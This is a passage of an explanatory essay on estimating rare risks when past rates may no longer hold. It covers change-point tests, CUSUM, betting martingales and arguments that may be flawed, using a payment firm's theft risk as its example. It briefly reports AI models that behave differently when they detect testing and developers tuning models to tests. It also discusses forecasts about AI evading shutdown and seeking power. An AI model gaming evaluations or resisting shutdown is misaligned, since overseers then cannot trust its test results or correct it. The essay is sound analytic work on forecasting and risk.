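The managers could begin with what kept the rate low, which is usually some mixture of skill, access, cost and motive. Suppose 500 people have the skill to rob a firm like this one, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying in any year. That comes to an average of one attempt every two years. If new tools give the same skill to 50,000 people, there will be about 50 attempts a year if the newcomers are as willing as the original 500, and about five if they are a tenth as willing. But if every attempt also needs a dishonest employee, and employees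 are no easier to recruit than before, the tools may make little difference. To find changes they have overlooked, the managers could use Klein's "premortem", a quick exercise in which they would imagine that the old rate had already proved badly wrong, then take two minutes to write down why.

A pattern is also less safe to rely on if someone, such as a thief, can gain by breaking it. Feedback can mislead the managers here too, for example when a firm's new safeguard has only sent the thieves elsewhere. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who checked his hunches about which patients would get typhoid by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients he had picked out, and his hunches kept coming true.

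The managers should then compare reference classes. Theirs gave 0.5%, 4.5% and 14%, but the differences matter only if they change a decision. If a theft would cost 100 million and a safeguard that prevents it costs 300,000 a year, the safeguard is worth buying at any probability above 0.3%, which all three estimates exceed. If the safeguard costs 2 million a year, the break-even point is 2%, and only the two higher estimates justify buying it. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that differences between risk models show which assumptions matter most. Agreement between the classes is less reassuring if they all come from the years before the new tools.

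Finally, the managers can test their method on an earlier break by giving it only the data from before the break and seeing how long its forecasts stay wrong. In the card-fraud example, the no-change rule would pass this test and the analyst's uncorrected model would fail it. For large thefts, they would have to use other firms' histories, such as the years when banking moved online. Jackson and colleagues warn that sources often disagree about how much damage an incident caused, which makes this kind of test difficult. The managers also risk choosing whichever method happens to fit a break everyone already knows about.

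### Looking back for a break

For events that happen often, the managers can add a statistical test. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard one in 1960, for cases where the analyst knows the date on which the pattern may have changed. In the manual for the statistics package Stata, the model's coefficients are β up to that date and β + δ afterwards. The analyst then tests whether δ is zero.

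Suppose the firm averaged 100 card frauds a month in the year before a new tool appeared and 120 in the year after, with a standard deviation of 20 within each year. The test statistic, F, measures how much better two averages fit the data than one, relative to the variation that remains. If the average had not changed, F would exceed 4.3 only 5% of the time. Here F is 6.0, so the analyst would conclude that the average has changed.

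Usually nobody knows the date of a possible break, so the analyst calculates F for every candidate date and keeps the largest value. Searching many dates makes a large F more likely to arise by chance, so the 5% threshold rises to roughly 8.6 with common settings. If the largest value in the firm's record were 6.0, it would no longer be good evidence of a break. The managers can avoid the higher threshold by writing down a suspicious date, such as the release of a new tool, before they look at the fraud figures.

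In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks, and *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes their strategy as the most widely used. The analyst first tests whether there are any breaks, then tests one break against two, and continues until another break no longer improves the fit enough. A test for a single break can easily miss a change if the series later returns to its earlier pattern, according to *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018). For example, fraud may rise for six months and then return to its old level.

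These searches are weakest for recent changes. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) explains that the analyst must exclude dates near both ends of the record. With 15% excluded at each end, a search of the firm's 24 months could not find a change that began in the last three, the one managers would most want to know about. The test is useless for large thefts, because 20 years of zeros contain no variation to analyse.

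### Watching each new case

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, checks each observation as it arrives. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954, and factories have long used it for quality control. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used it to find the step at which a language model's reasoning turns from uncertain to confident.

The user chooses an old rate and a feared new one, and keeps a running score that starts at zero:

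Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log likelihood ratio).

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the latest observation at the new rate divided by its probability at the old rate. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose false payment requests from outsiders used to get past the firm's first check in 10% of weeks, and the managers fear that the rate has risen to 30%. A week with such a breach adds ln(0.3/0.1), or 1.10, to the score, and a week without one subtracts 0.25. They set the threshold at 3, about the natural logarithm of 20.

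| Week | Breach? | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | −0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | No | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | No | −0.25 | 0.85 |
| 5 | Yes | +1.10 | 1.95 |
| 6 | Yes | +1.10 | 3.04 |

The alarm sounds in week 6. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long quiet spell can't push it so low that it hides a later change. But the rule will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes. With this threshold, the average wait for one is at least 20 weeks, and usually a good deal longer.

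According to *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* (2026), a physics paper that uses the rule, a 1971 proof shows that the rule detects changes about as quickly as possible when false alarms must be very rare. But the user must know the breach rates before and after the change, and the rate for a new kind of attacker isn't known in advance. If the rule is designed for a rise to 30% of weeks but breaches rise only to 15%, the score still falls slightly on average, so the rule would probably take a long time to detect the change.

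### Betting that the order matters

Vladimir Vovk and his co-authors developed a method that needs neither rate. It tests exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the cases carries no information. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, describes it as a game in which someone starts with a stake of 1 and bets against that assumption:

1. Give each new case a score for how strange it is, such as the size of a fraud compared with the customer's usual spending.
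2. Find the share of cases so far that are stranger. If the cases are exchangeable, this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Before seeing the next share, bet on where it will fall, at odds that are fair if the cases are exchangeable.
4. Multiply the stake by the payoff and repeat.

A fair game of this kind is a martingale, meaning the expected stake after the next bet equals the current stake. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a stake that can't go below zero has at most a 1 in c chance of ever growing to c times its starting value. A stake that grows twentyfold is therefore evidence against exchangeability at the 5% level, and one that grows a hundredfold is evidence at the 1% level. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays within these limits however long the bettor plays, which isn't true of CUSUM.

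In the simplest version, the bettor expects strange cases and multiplies the stake after each case by 1.5 − p, where p is the share of cases stranger than the new one. If each new fraud is stranger than 80% of the others, p is 0.2 and the stake grows by 30% each time. It passes 20 times its starting value at the twelfth fraud.

Vovk demonstrates a more elaborate version on 9,298 handwritten digits from a well-known dataset. With the digits in their original order, the stake grew to nearly five billion billion, so the later digits clearly differed from the earlier ones. When he shuffled them, the stake fell to 0.014. He describes detecting a new kind of attack on a computer system as a typical use. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) applies the method to deciding when a prediction model needs new training.

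As the shuffled digits also show, the main drawback is that the bettor loses money while nothing is changing. The simple bet typically loses about 4.4% of the remaining money on each case, so only about 1% of the original stake is left after 100 ordinary frauds. The same run of strange frauds would then take 29 cases to set off the alarm instead of 12.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, found that one earlier method's median detection delay grew about ninefold when the change came after 4,000 normal cases. Their own method divides the stake among many bettors who start at different times. A bettor who starts just after the change has lost nothing on the earlier cases, but later starters get smaller shares, so the extra evidence needed grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period. It roughly doubles when that period goes from 100 cases to 10,000.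 After 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases, their detector was two to five times faster than the alternatives. They also prove that no method with the same lifetime limit on false alarms can avoid this logarithmic growth.

Liu and colleagues compare every new case with a fixed set of old ones. If the firm kept adding new frauds to that set, the fiftieth fraud of a new kind would look normal because the set would already include the previous 49.

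A bettor can also miss a change by betting on the wrong kind. Suppose tiny test payments and very large frauds both become more common, while mid-sized payments become rarer. The average share stays at 0.5, so a bettor who expects it to rise or fall gains nothing. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, adds bets on other changes in the distribution of shares, including one that gains when the shares cluster near 0 and 1.

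Many changes are harmless, and if each one set off an alarm, the managers would soon ignore it. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the example of software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An influx of young adults changes the data but doesn't make the software less accurate, because it was trained on many such patients. A new microbe that causes unusually severe illness in children makes its predictions wrong. Their method adjusts for mild changes in who the patients are and raises an alarm only for changes it can't adjust for. The payment firm would similarly want an alarm when thieves find a new way to rob its customers, but not when many new customers join.

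*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines the monitor's own assumptions. If each week the firm forecasts fraud over the next four weeks and monitors the errors, one bad week will affect four forecasts in a row. Those errors are not exchangeable even if fraud hasn't changed, so the limit on false alarms no longer holds.

### Four surprises with one cause

People make a similar mistake when they weigh evidence without a formal monitor. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters to all four AI results that later occurred. Based on the Forecasting Research Institute's published figures, the experts' probabilities were 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 times as high. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios to find that the evidence favours the experts by about 65 to 1. Someone who began with no preference between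 the two groups' views of AI would then be more than 98% sure that the experts' view was better.

But all four results depended on better language models. Suppose both groups thought each result had a 90% chance if these models improved fast and a 3% chance if they improved slowly. Suppose also that the experts gave fast progress a 25% chance and the superforecasters gave it 8%. These invented figures produce average probabilities of about 25% and 10% for each result, close to what the groups really said. The chance of all four results together is then 16% for the experts and 5% for the superforecasters, a ratio of only about 3 to 1. The same undecided person would now be 76% sure.

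Nearly all of that evidence comes from the first success, which has a ratio of 2.5. That success indicates that progress is probably fast, so both groups then expect the other three. The real forecasts may have been less closely linked, so the right ratio probably lies between 3 and 65, and nobody can calculate it from the four separate probabilities. The managers should be equally careful if thirty firms report a strange fraud in the same week. If all thirty thieves bought the same tool, the reports are good evidence of one change rather than thirty.

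### Ten quiet years

Now suppose the annual risk of a large theft may have risen from 1% to 5%, and the firm then has ten years without one. The probability of a quiet year is 0.95 if the risk has risen and 0.99 if it hasn't, so the likelihood ratio is

(0.95/0.99)¹⁰ = 0.66.

After a quiet decade, a manager who thought the chance of a rise was 50% should lower it only to 40%. It would take 73 quiet years to reach a ratio of 1 in 20.

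A theft would be much stronger evidence of a rise, because it is five times as likely at a yearly risk of 5% as at 1%. But if the managers use the first theft as their alarm, they will wait 20 years for it on average even if the risk is 5%, and by then they will have lost the money. If the risk is still 1%, they will get a false alarm about once a century.

Pooling records from many firms strengthens the evidence if the new risk affects every firm and thefts at different firms are independent. Under those assumptions, if fifty firms were all quiet for two years, the 100 firm-years would give a ratio of about 62 to 1 against a rise. But if one gang has the new method and hasn't started using it, all fifty records are quiet for the same reason, and together they provide little more evidence than one record would.

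### Earlier and more frequent steps

Since thefts are too rare to monitor, the managers have to monitor something that happens before them. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which is about spotting when a language model starts making things up, gives a useful approximation. When false alarms have to be very rare, the average delay is

ln(average time between false alarms) / information per observation.

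Information here means the average amount that each observation adds to the log likelihood ratio once the change has happened. If the annual risk of theft rises from 1% to 5%, this is 0.04 a year. If the share of weeks with a breach of the first check rises from 10% to 30%, it is 0.15 a week, or about 8 a year. The weekly record therefore provides nearly 200 times as much information a year, and the managers could expect to notice the change in months.

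Breaches of the first check are near misses, and the managers can track other early signs in the same way. The attack tree put the cheapest theft at 40,000, so they could ask each year whether an attacker could now do it for 10,000. They can also track capabilities, for instance by paying testers to try the later steps of each route with the newest tools. This gives them data that doesn't depend on when real thieves decide to act.

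The forecast still depends on how often an early step leads to the later ones. If near misses occur in 10% of weeks, the firm has about five a year, and if one in 500 would go on to become a large theft, the annual risk is about 1%. If they occur in 30% of weeks, the firm has about 16 a year and the risk is about 3%, but only if the one-in-500 figure is still right. The managers still need the stable-structure assumption, but only for the later steps, where a new kind of attacker might be much better or much worse than the old ones.

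The number of near misses can also rise for good reasons. A better second check turns some thefts into near misses, and a campaign to encourage reporting raises the count without any change in the attacks. More dangerously, the count can fall while the risk rises. If managers reward departments for low numbers, staff may stop reporting, and a thief who knows that the firm counts suspicious requests may spend longer preparing one that looks ordinary.

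Tests of AI capability have similar weaknesses. The experts convened by Jackson and colleagues regarded benchmarks as signs that a capability exists, not as measures of how likely or harmful its use would be. Developers can tune a model to a test or leave out bad results, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Once every model scores near the maximum, the test can no longer measure improvement. Records of real incidents don't make up for these weaknesses, because they often omit which tools the attackers used and whether AI made any difference.

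An accurate indicator can still measure the wrong step. For example, anyone who treated the virology troubleshooting test as a direct measure of danger would probably have expected AI to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. The managers can reduce this problem by tracking several steps at once and asking whether an attacker could bypass each one.

### A checklist

| Question | If yes | If no |
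|---|---|---|
| Is whatever kept the rate low still in place? | Start from the base rate. | Keep the base rate for routes the change doesn't affect, and estimate the others step by step. |
| Could someone gain by breaking the pattern? | Use past frequencies for totals over many targets, not for one target or method. | Past frequencies can serve for a single case too. |
| Do reasonable reference classes lead to the same decision? | Stop refining the estimate and act. | Report the range, and look for the assumption that divides the classes. |
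| Would the method have coped with an earlier break? | Keep it, and allow for the time it took to recover. | Correct it with recent errors, or widen the range if there are none. |
| Do outcomes arrive often enough to reveal a change in time? | Monitor them with CUSUM or a betting test. | Don't treat silence as safety. Monitor earlier steps. |
| Do several signals share one cause? | Count them as little more than one piece of evidence. | Multiply their likelihood ratios. |
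| Has an early indicator moved? | Check for changes in reporting, then re-estimate that step and the ones after it. | Check whether attackers could avoid the step or hide it before relying on the old estimate. |

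## How can the two methods be used together?

The payment firm's managers have two estimates of the chance that a new kind of attacker will steal a large sum next year. Laplace's rule, applied to the firm's 20 years without such a theft, gives 4.5%, and their fault tree gives 9.7%. Each estimate uses information that the other lacks. The 20-year record reflects obstacles that nobody thought to list in the tree, while the tree includes tools that did not exist for most of those years.

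### Adjusting the base rate

The most conservative approach is to start from a base rate and adjust it only for causes shown to have changed. Suppose the 50 similar firms' rate of 0.4% a year is the product of an 8% chance of a serious attempt and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. Hired testers then try the new tools and succeed 15% of the time. Nobody has evidence about the number of attempts, so the managers keep the 8% figure and triple the overall rate to 1.2%.

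The managers then depart from the record only when they have evidence that a colleague can check. A frightening story isn't enough to change the estimate, which protects them from the inflation that detailed scenarios can cause. But following the rule also means treating a lack of evidence as if it showed that nothing had changed. If attempts have quadrupled without anyone noticing, the true risk is 4.8%, and the managers may find out only from the thefts. They could relax the rule and allow for an even chance that attempts have quadrupled, which would raise the estimate from 1.2% to 3%, but that even chance would be the kind of guess the rule was meant to exclude.

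Multiplying a base rate also can't account for a route that did not exist before. If the new tools let a thief avoid the approval check, the past rate for that route is zero, and so is any multiple of it. The managers have to estimate the new route separately and add it. Similarly, the pooled 0.5% describes familiar thieves and the tree's 9.7% describes the new kind. If the two risks are independent, the chance of a large theft by either kind of thief is about 10%, slightly higher than both figures.

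Jackson and colleagues expect that as criminals build AI into ordinary attacks, it will become difficult to collect baseline data on attacks carried out without AI, and therefore to estimate how much AI has added. Researchers may then have to measure the difference in experiments with recruited participants, as Active Site did for laboratory work.

### Averaging the estimates

The managers can average two estimates of the same event. Equal weights on 4.5% and 9.7% give 7.1%. If one estimate is too high and the other too low, the average will usually be closer to the truth than the worse of the two, and sometimes closer than both. A record and a fault tree have different weaknesses, so some of their errors have a reasonable chance of cancelling out.

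Now suppose the managers should buy a safeguard if the risk is above 8%. The tree's estimate is above that threshold and the record's is below it, so the two methods lead to different decisions. The average of 7.1% is also below the threshold, but someone who saw only the average would not know about this conflict. Estimates of 7.0% and 7.2% would have the same average, but both would be below the threshold.

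The gap between the two estimates makes it worth paying to find out which is right. Suppose the safeguard costs 8 million a year and would certainly prevent a theft costing 100 million. If the managers think 4.5% and 9.7% are equally likely to be the true yearly chance of theft, they should go without the safeguard and accept an expected loss of 7.1 million. If they could first find out which figure was right, they would buy the safeguard at 9.7% and accept an expected loss of 4.5 million at 4.5%, for an average cost of 6.25 million. They should therefore pay up to 850,000 to find out. If the estimates were 7.0% and 7.2%, finding out would be worth nothing, because the managers would go without the safeguard either way.

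Unequal weights could also change the decision. The average passes 8% once the tree's weight is above about two thirds, so the managers need some basis for choosing between a tree weight of 60% and one of 70%. Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its past predictive skill and has produced well-calibrated forecasts. But weather forecasters get a new outcome every day, whereas ten years without an attack would raise the record's weight only from 50% to about 64%, if neither estimate changed.

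Forecasters could decide how much weight to give each method by testing both on something more frequent, such as next month's breaches of the first check. The results would provide some evidence, but a method that predicts breaches well may be poor at predicting what a skilled thief does next.

Averaging does not solve the reference class problem either. If the managers replace the rate from their own 20 years with the pooled rate of 0.5%, the average falls to 5.1%, and if they use the 14% from the last five years, it rises to 12%. The method of averaging also matters when the estimates are far apart. On the log-odds scale that the Good Judgment Project used, 0.5% and 9.7% average to 2.3% instead of 5.1%.

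### Allowing for a flawed argument

A more principled source of weights is the chance that an argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives only the probability of a disaster if the reasoning behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

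Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it does, the overall probability is about one in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), or 100,000 times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues use one in a thousand for both numbers in their example and get about one in a million. In both examples, as when the managers allowed for a flawed tree, nearly all of the probability comes from the possible flaw.

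Serious flaws are common enough to matter at this scale. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retraction catches only mistakes that somebody notices. One safety analysis for a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk of destroying the Earth below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one.

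*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist speaking in Oxford about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider claimed even more confidence than that, giving probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. A person could be right to dismiss the danger and still have no good reason to trust any argument that much.

The probability of disaster if the argument is flawed is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it should be for the collider. The result depends heavily on this guess. If the chance of a flaw stays at 1%, raising the guess from one in a million to one in ten raises the overall probability of disaster from about one in 100 million to about one in 1,000.

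A flaw in an argument doesn't mean that its conclusion is false. After the Brookhaven accelerator had run for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that its safety case had given too much weight to Earth's survival. If Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Ord and colleagues rightly use this to show that experts can miss important flaws. But when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the argument, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than before. We can't tell from one case how dangerous flawed arguments are in general, but this one is a reason not to assume without support that the risk is high when an argument is flawed.

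For the collider, Ord and colleagues work backward from an acceptable level of risk. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They say anyone who wants to go ahead should give reasons for believing a figure that low. This is a better use of the formula than reporting "one in a million" as a finding, because people can see which claim they need to defend.

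Unlike the physicists, the payment firm's managers can estimate the risk if their tree is flawed, because they can use the 4.5% base rate from their record. With an 80% chance that the tree is sound, the overall risk is 0.8 × 9.7% + 0.2 × 4.5%, or 8.7%. This is the same weighted average as before, but the weight is now the chance that the tree is sound. If the managers think that chance is more than about two thirds, they should buy the safeguard. They could try to estimate it from how often their past analyses left out something important.

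In this case, doubt about the argument lowers the estimate. Such doubt raises the estimate for the collider only because almost any alternative to one in a billion is higher.

Adding an independent argument helps more than refining an existing one. A 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to fear black holes. Several physical theories imply that the black holes would decay at once. If they didn't decay, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing, all three would fail one time in a million. If they shared a mistaken theory, the chance could be much higher. Combining a base rate with a fault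 tree is attractive for the same reason, because a branch missing from the tree doesn't affect the count behind the base rate.

Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own paper. Even with a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the estimate in their example would still rise from one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

### Questions that resolve soon

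The managers can look for an event that would show how far to trust each estimate, instead of guessing. Suppose one manager trusts the tree's estimate and another trusts the record's. They agree to hire testers to try to get a false payment past the approval check within three months, and each manager forecasts the result and what it would imply.

| | Chance that testers succeed | Theft risk if they succeed | Theft risk if they fail | Overall |
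|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who believes the tree | 50% | 14.4% | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| Manager who believes the record | 10% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The managers' forecasts start 5.2 percentage points apart. They will be 0.9 points apart if the testers succeed and 1.5 points apart if the testers fail. The gap narrows either way because the managers mostly agree about what each result would mean and disagree about which is likely. The test also provides an outcome within months that can be used to score a forecast about a theft that may never happen.

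Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose organising questions like this into conditional trees. Each branch is an event that people can check within a few years, and each answer changes the probability of the distant disaster. To judge whether a question belongs in the tree, they divide the difference it makes by the disagreement that remains:

evidence ratio = |average forecast if yes − average forecast if no| / average spread of forecasts within each answer.

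The paper adds a small constant to the denominator to keep it from being zero. The managers' question scores well because their average forecast would be about 14% after a yes and 4% after a no, and the managers would nearly agree in both cases. Karger and his co-authors contrast a useful question about AI with one about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, which would score close to zero.

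A good question also needs an uncertain answer. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly increase fears of nuclear extinction, but it is so unlikely that asking about it will almost never teach anyone anything. A minor naval clash in the South China Sea is much more likely but would provide little evidence about extinction. The proposal recommends looking for events between these extremes.

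The disaster may be decades away, so Karger and his co-authors also suggest "reciprocal scoring", in which two teams of accurate forecasters each predict the other team's median forecast and learn within days how well they did. This quick feedback should encourage people to work carefully on questions that nobody can score for years. The proposal cites a 2021 experiment in which forecasters who predicted one another were often as accurate as those who predicted the event directly.

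Asking two teams to predict each other's forecasts can't reveal a mistake that both teams share. Before the Active Site trial, two teams of virologists could have predicted each other's forecasts very accurately while greatly overestimating how well the novices would do. Karger and his co-authors accept that teams can agree and still be wrong, and they would trust the method only where it also improves accuracy on questions with real outcomes. That improvement might not carry over to forecasts of a novel attack, which people can't check in the same way.

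People may also fail to follow their own conditional forecasts. This seems to have happened in the biological-risk surveys, where the median stayed at 0.3% instead of moving towards 1.5%. The managers should therefore write down now what they would do, as well as what they would believe, after each test result.

### What the AI forecasters could not settle

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It was searching for questions that might bring together people who disagreed about AI. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven experts who were worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The institute described the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), and Rosenberg,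 Karger and colleagues (2025) later published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

They forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of that fall was due to persuasion, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

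Participants looked for "cruxes", questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their forecasts the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' forecasts by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

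In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the organisers, explains why the effect is so small. The sceptics thought there was only about a 1% chance that METR would report this finding. If it did, they would raise their forecast of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, which is still far below the worried group's forecast. If it didn't, their forecast would fall only to about 0.09%. The two managers had agreed about what the test results would mean, but the two groups of AI forecasters would still disagree widely whatever METR found.

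Some questions mattered a good deal to one side. The institute illustrates the better ones with a worried person whose forecast starts at 25%. This person gives some event a 20% chance, and would drop to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. But the two groups generally found different evidence informative. The worried group's best questions were about whether researchers could make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people give them, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects get a lot of attention, but learning about them would not have changed either group's forecasts much.

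The groups disagreed less about the distant future than in their headline forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a very large fall in population or a severe loss of wellbeing within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their remaining disagreement was about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, compared with 2045 for the median worried participant.

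The two groups also started from different reference classes. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began with what happened to less intelligent species, such as large mammals, when humans arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. The groups therefore disagreed about which base rate to use and about whether to rely on base rates or causal reasoning, and no single result by 2030 was likely to settle either question.

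The institute had recruited people because they disagreed strongly, so they were probably harder to persuade than most. Scientists in other fields seem to change their minds somewhat more often. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of people who had taken part in such projects said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% said it was complicated. Another criticism, made in *the rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, is that readers can't use the institute's cruxes to improve their own picture of how the world works. This seems fair, because a reader can know that a METR finding would move a sceptic from 0.1% to 1% without knowing whether the move would be justified.

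### Deciding without an agreed number

People who disagree about a probability can still agree about what to do. One of the sceptics wrote that "there should be no difference in the policy response" to a 1% and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying. That view is sensible for cheap precautions that either probability would justify, but less convincing for expensive ones, because an expected loss 25 times as large can justify spending much more.

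Karger and his co-authors suggest comparing measures by how much each reduces absolute risk per unit of cost. Halving a risk of one in 1,000 is worth a hundred times as much as halving a risk of one in 100,000. Managers who disagree about the level of risk can still agree on the best measure to buy if they rank the measures in the same order. Jackson and colleagues add that the evidence needed depends on how the estimates will be used. Rough estimates may be enough to rank safeguards, but a regulator enforcing a risk limit may need deliberately cautious estimates.

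Measures that work against many routes are especially useful when the list may be incomplete. Suppose the firm can either block the deception route completely or delay every large payment by a day. The delay would halve the chance of success on every route, including unlisted ones. The table shows the annual risk of theft if the unlisted routes carry a 2% risk, as the managers guessed, or 5%.

| Measure | Unlisted routes at 2% | Unlisted routes at 5% |
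|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 12.5% |
| Block the deception route | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| Delay large payments | 4.9% | 6.4% |

If the managers' list is as complete as they think, the two measures are equally good. If they have missed more than they think, the delay is better, and its advantage grows if thieves respond to the block by switching to stolen credentials. But these results assume that the delay also works against routes nobody has described. If it didn't, the risk with the delay would be 5.9% or 8.8%, and blocking deception would be better in both columns.

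To find broad measures, the managers could borrow a framework from research on natural disasters. Nathaniel Cooke, in an introduction to the field for forecasters, explains that a disaster depends on the hazard that sets it off, who or what is exposed, how vulnerable they are, what resources they have to cope, and how people respond. Forecasters often concentrate on the hazard, which here is the thief with the new tool, but the firm may have more control over the other parts. It can keep less money in accounts that thieves can reach, hold reserves, and practise recalling a payment with its bank. These measures would help whether the thief used a stolen password or a method nobody had imagined.

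A broad measure can also fail on many routes at once. If every route depends on the same delay, a thief who learns to avoid it weakens the defences on all of them. Cooke also describes research on complex systems showing that safety features can create new ways for a system to fail and make staff complacent.

None of this justifies preparing for every harm someone can imagine. Separate safeguards for 200 methods, at 300,000 a year each, would cost the firm 60 million a year to avoid an expected loss of 9.7 million. There is no limit to the possible entries, and being unable to rule out a harm is not evidence that it is likely. Philosophers use the term "Pascal's mugging" for the mistake of letting a tiny probability of an enormous loss control a decision.

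*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on AI risk, replies to this objection that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That answers the objection only if the claims deserve some trust. Its stronger point is that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to choose using rough and disputed probabilities because nothing better exists.

Ord and colleagues offer a way to dismiss some imagined harms. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, or describe how it would. Not dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. This reasoning doesn't apply to a theft with tools that testers have already used against the firm's own approval check. The managers can describe the steps, and they have no similar reason to think that leaving the check unrepaired would make the firm safer. They could reasonably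 pay to repair that check, delay large payments, and leave most of the 200 methods without specific safeguards.
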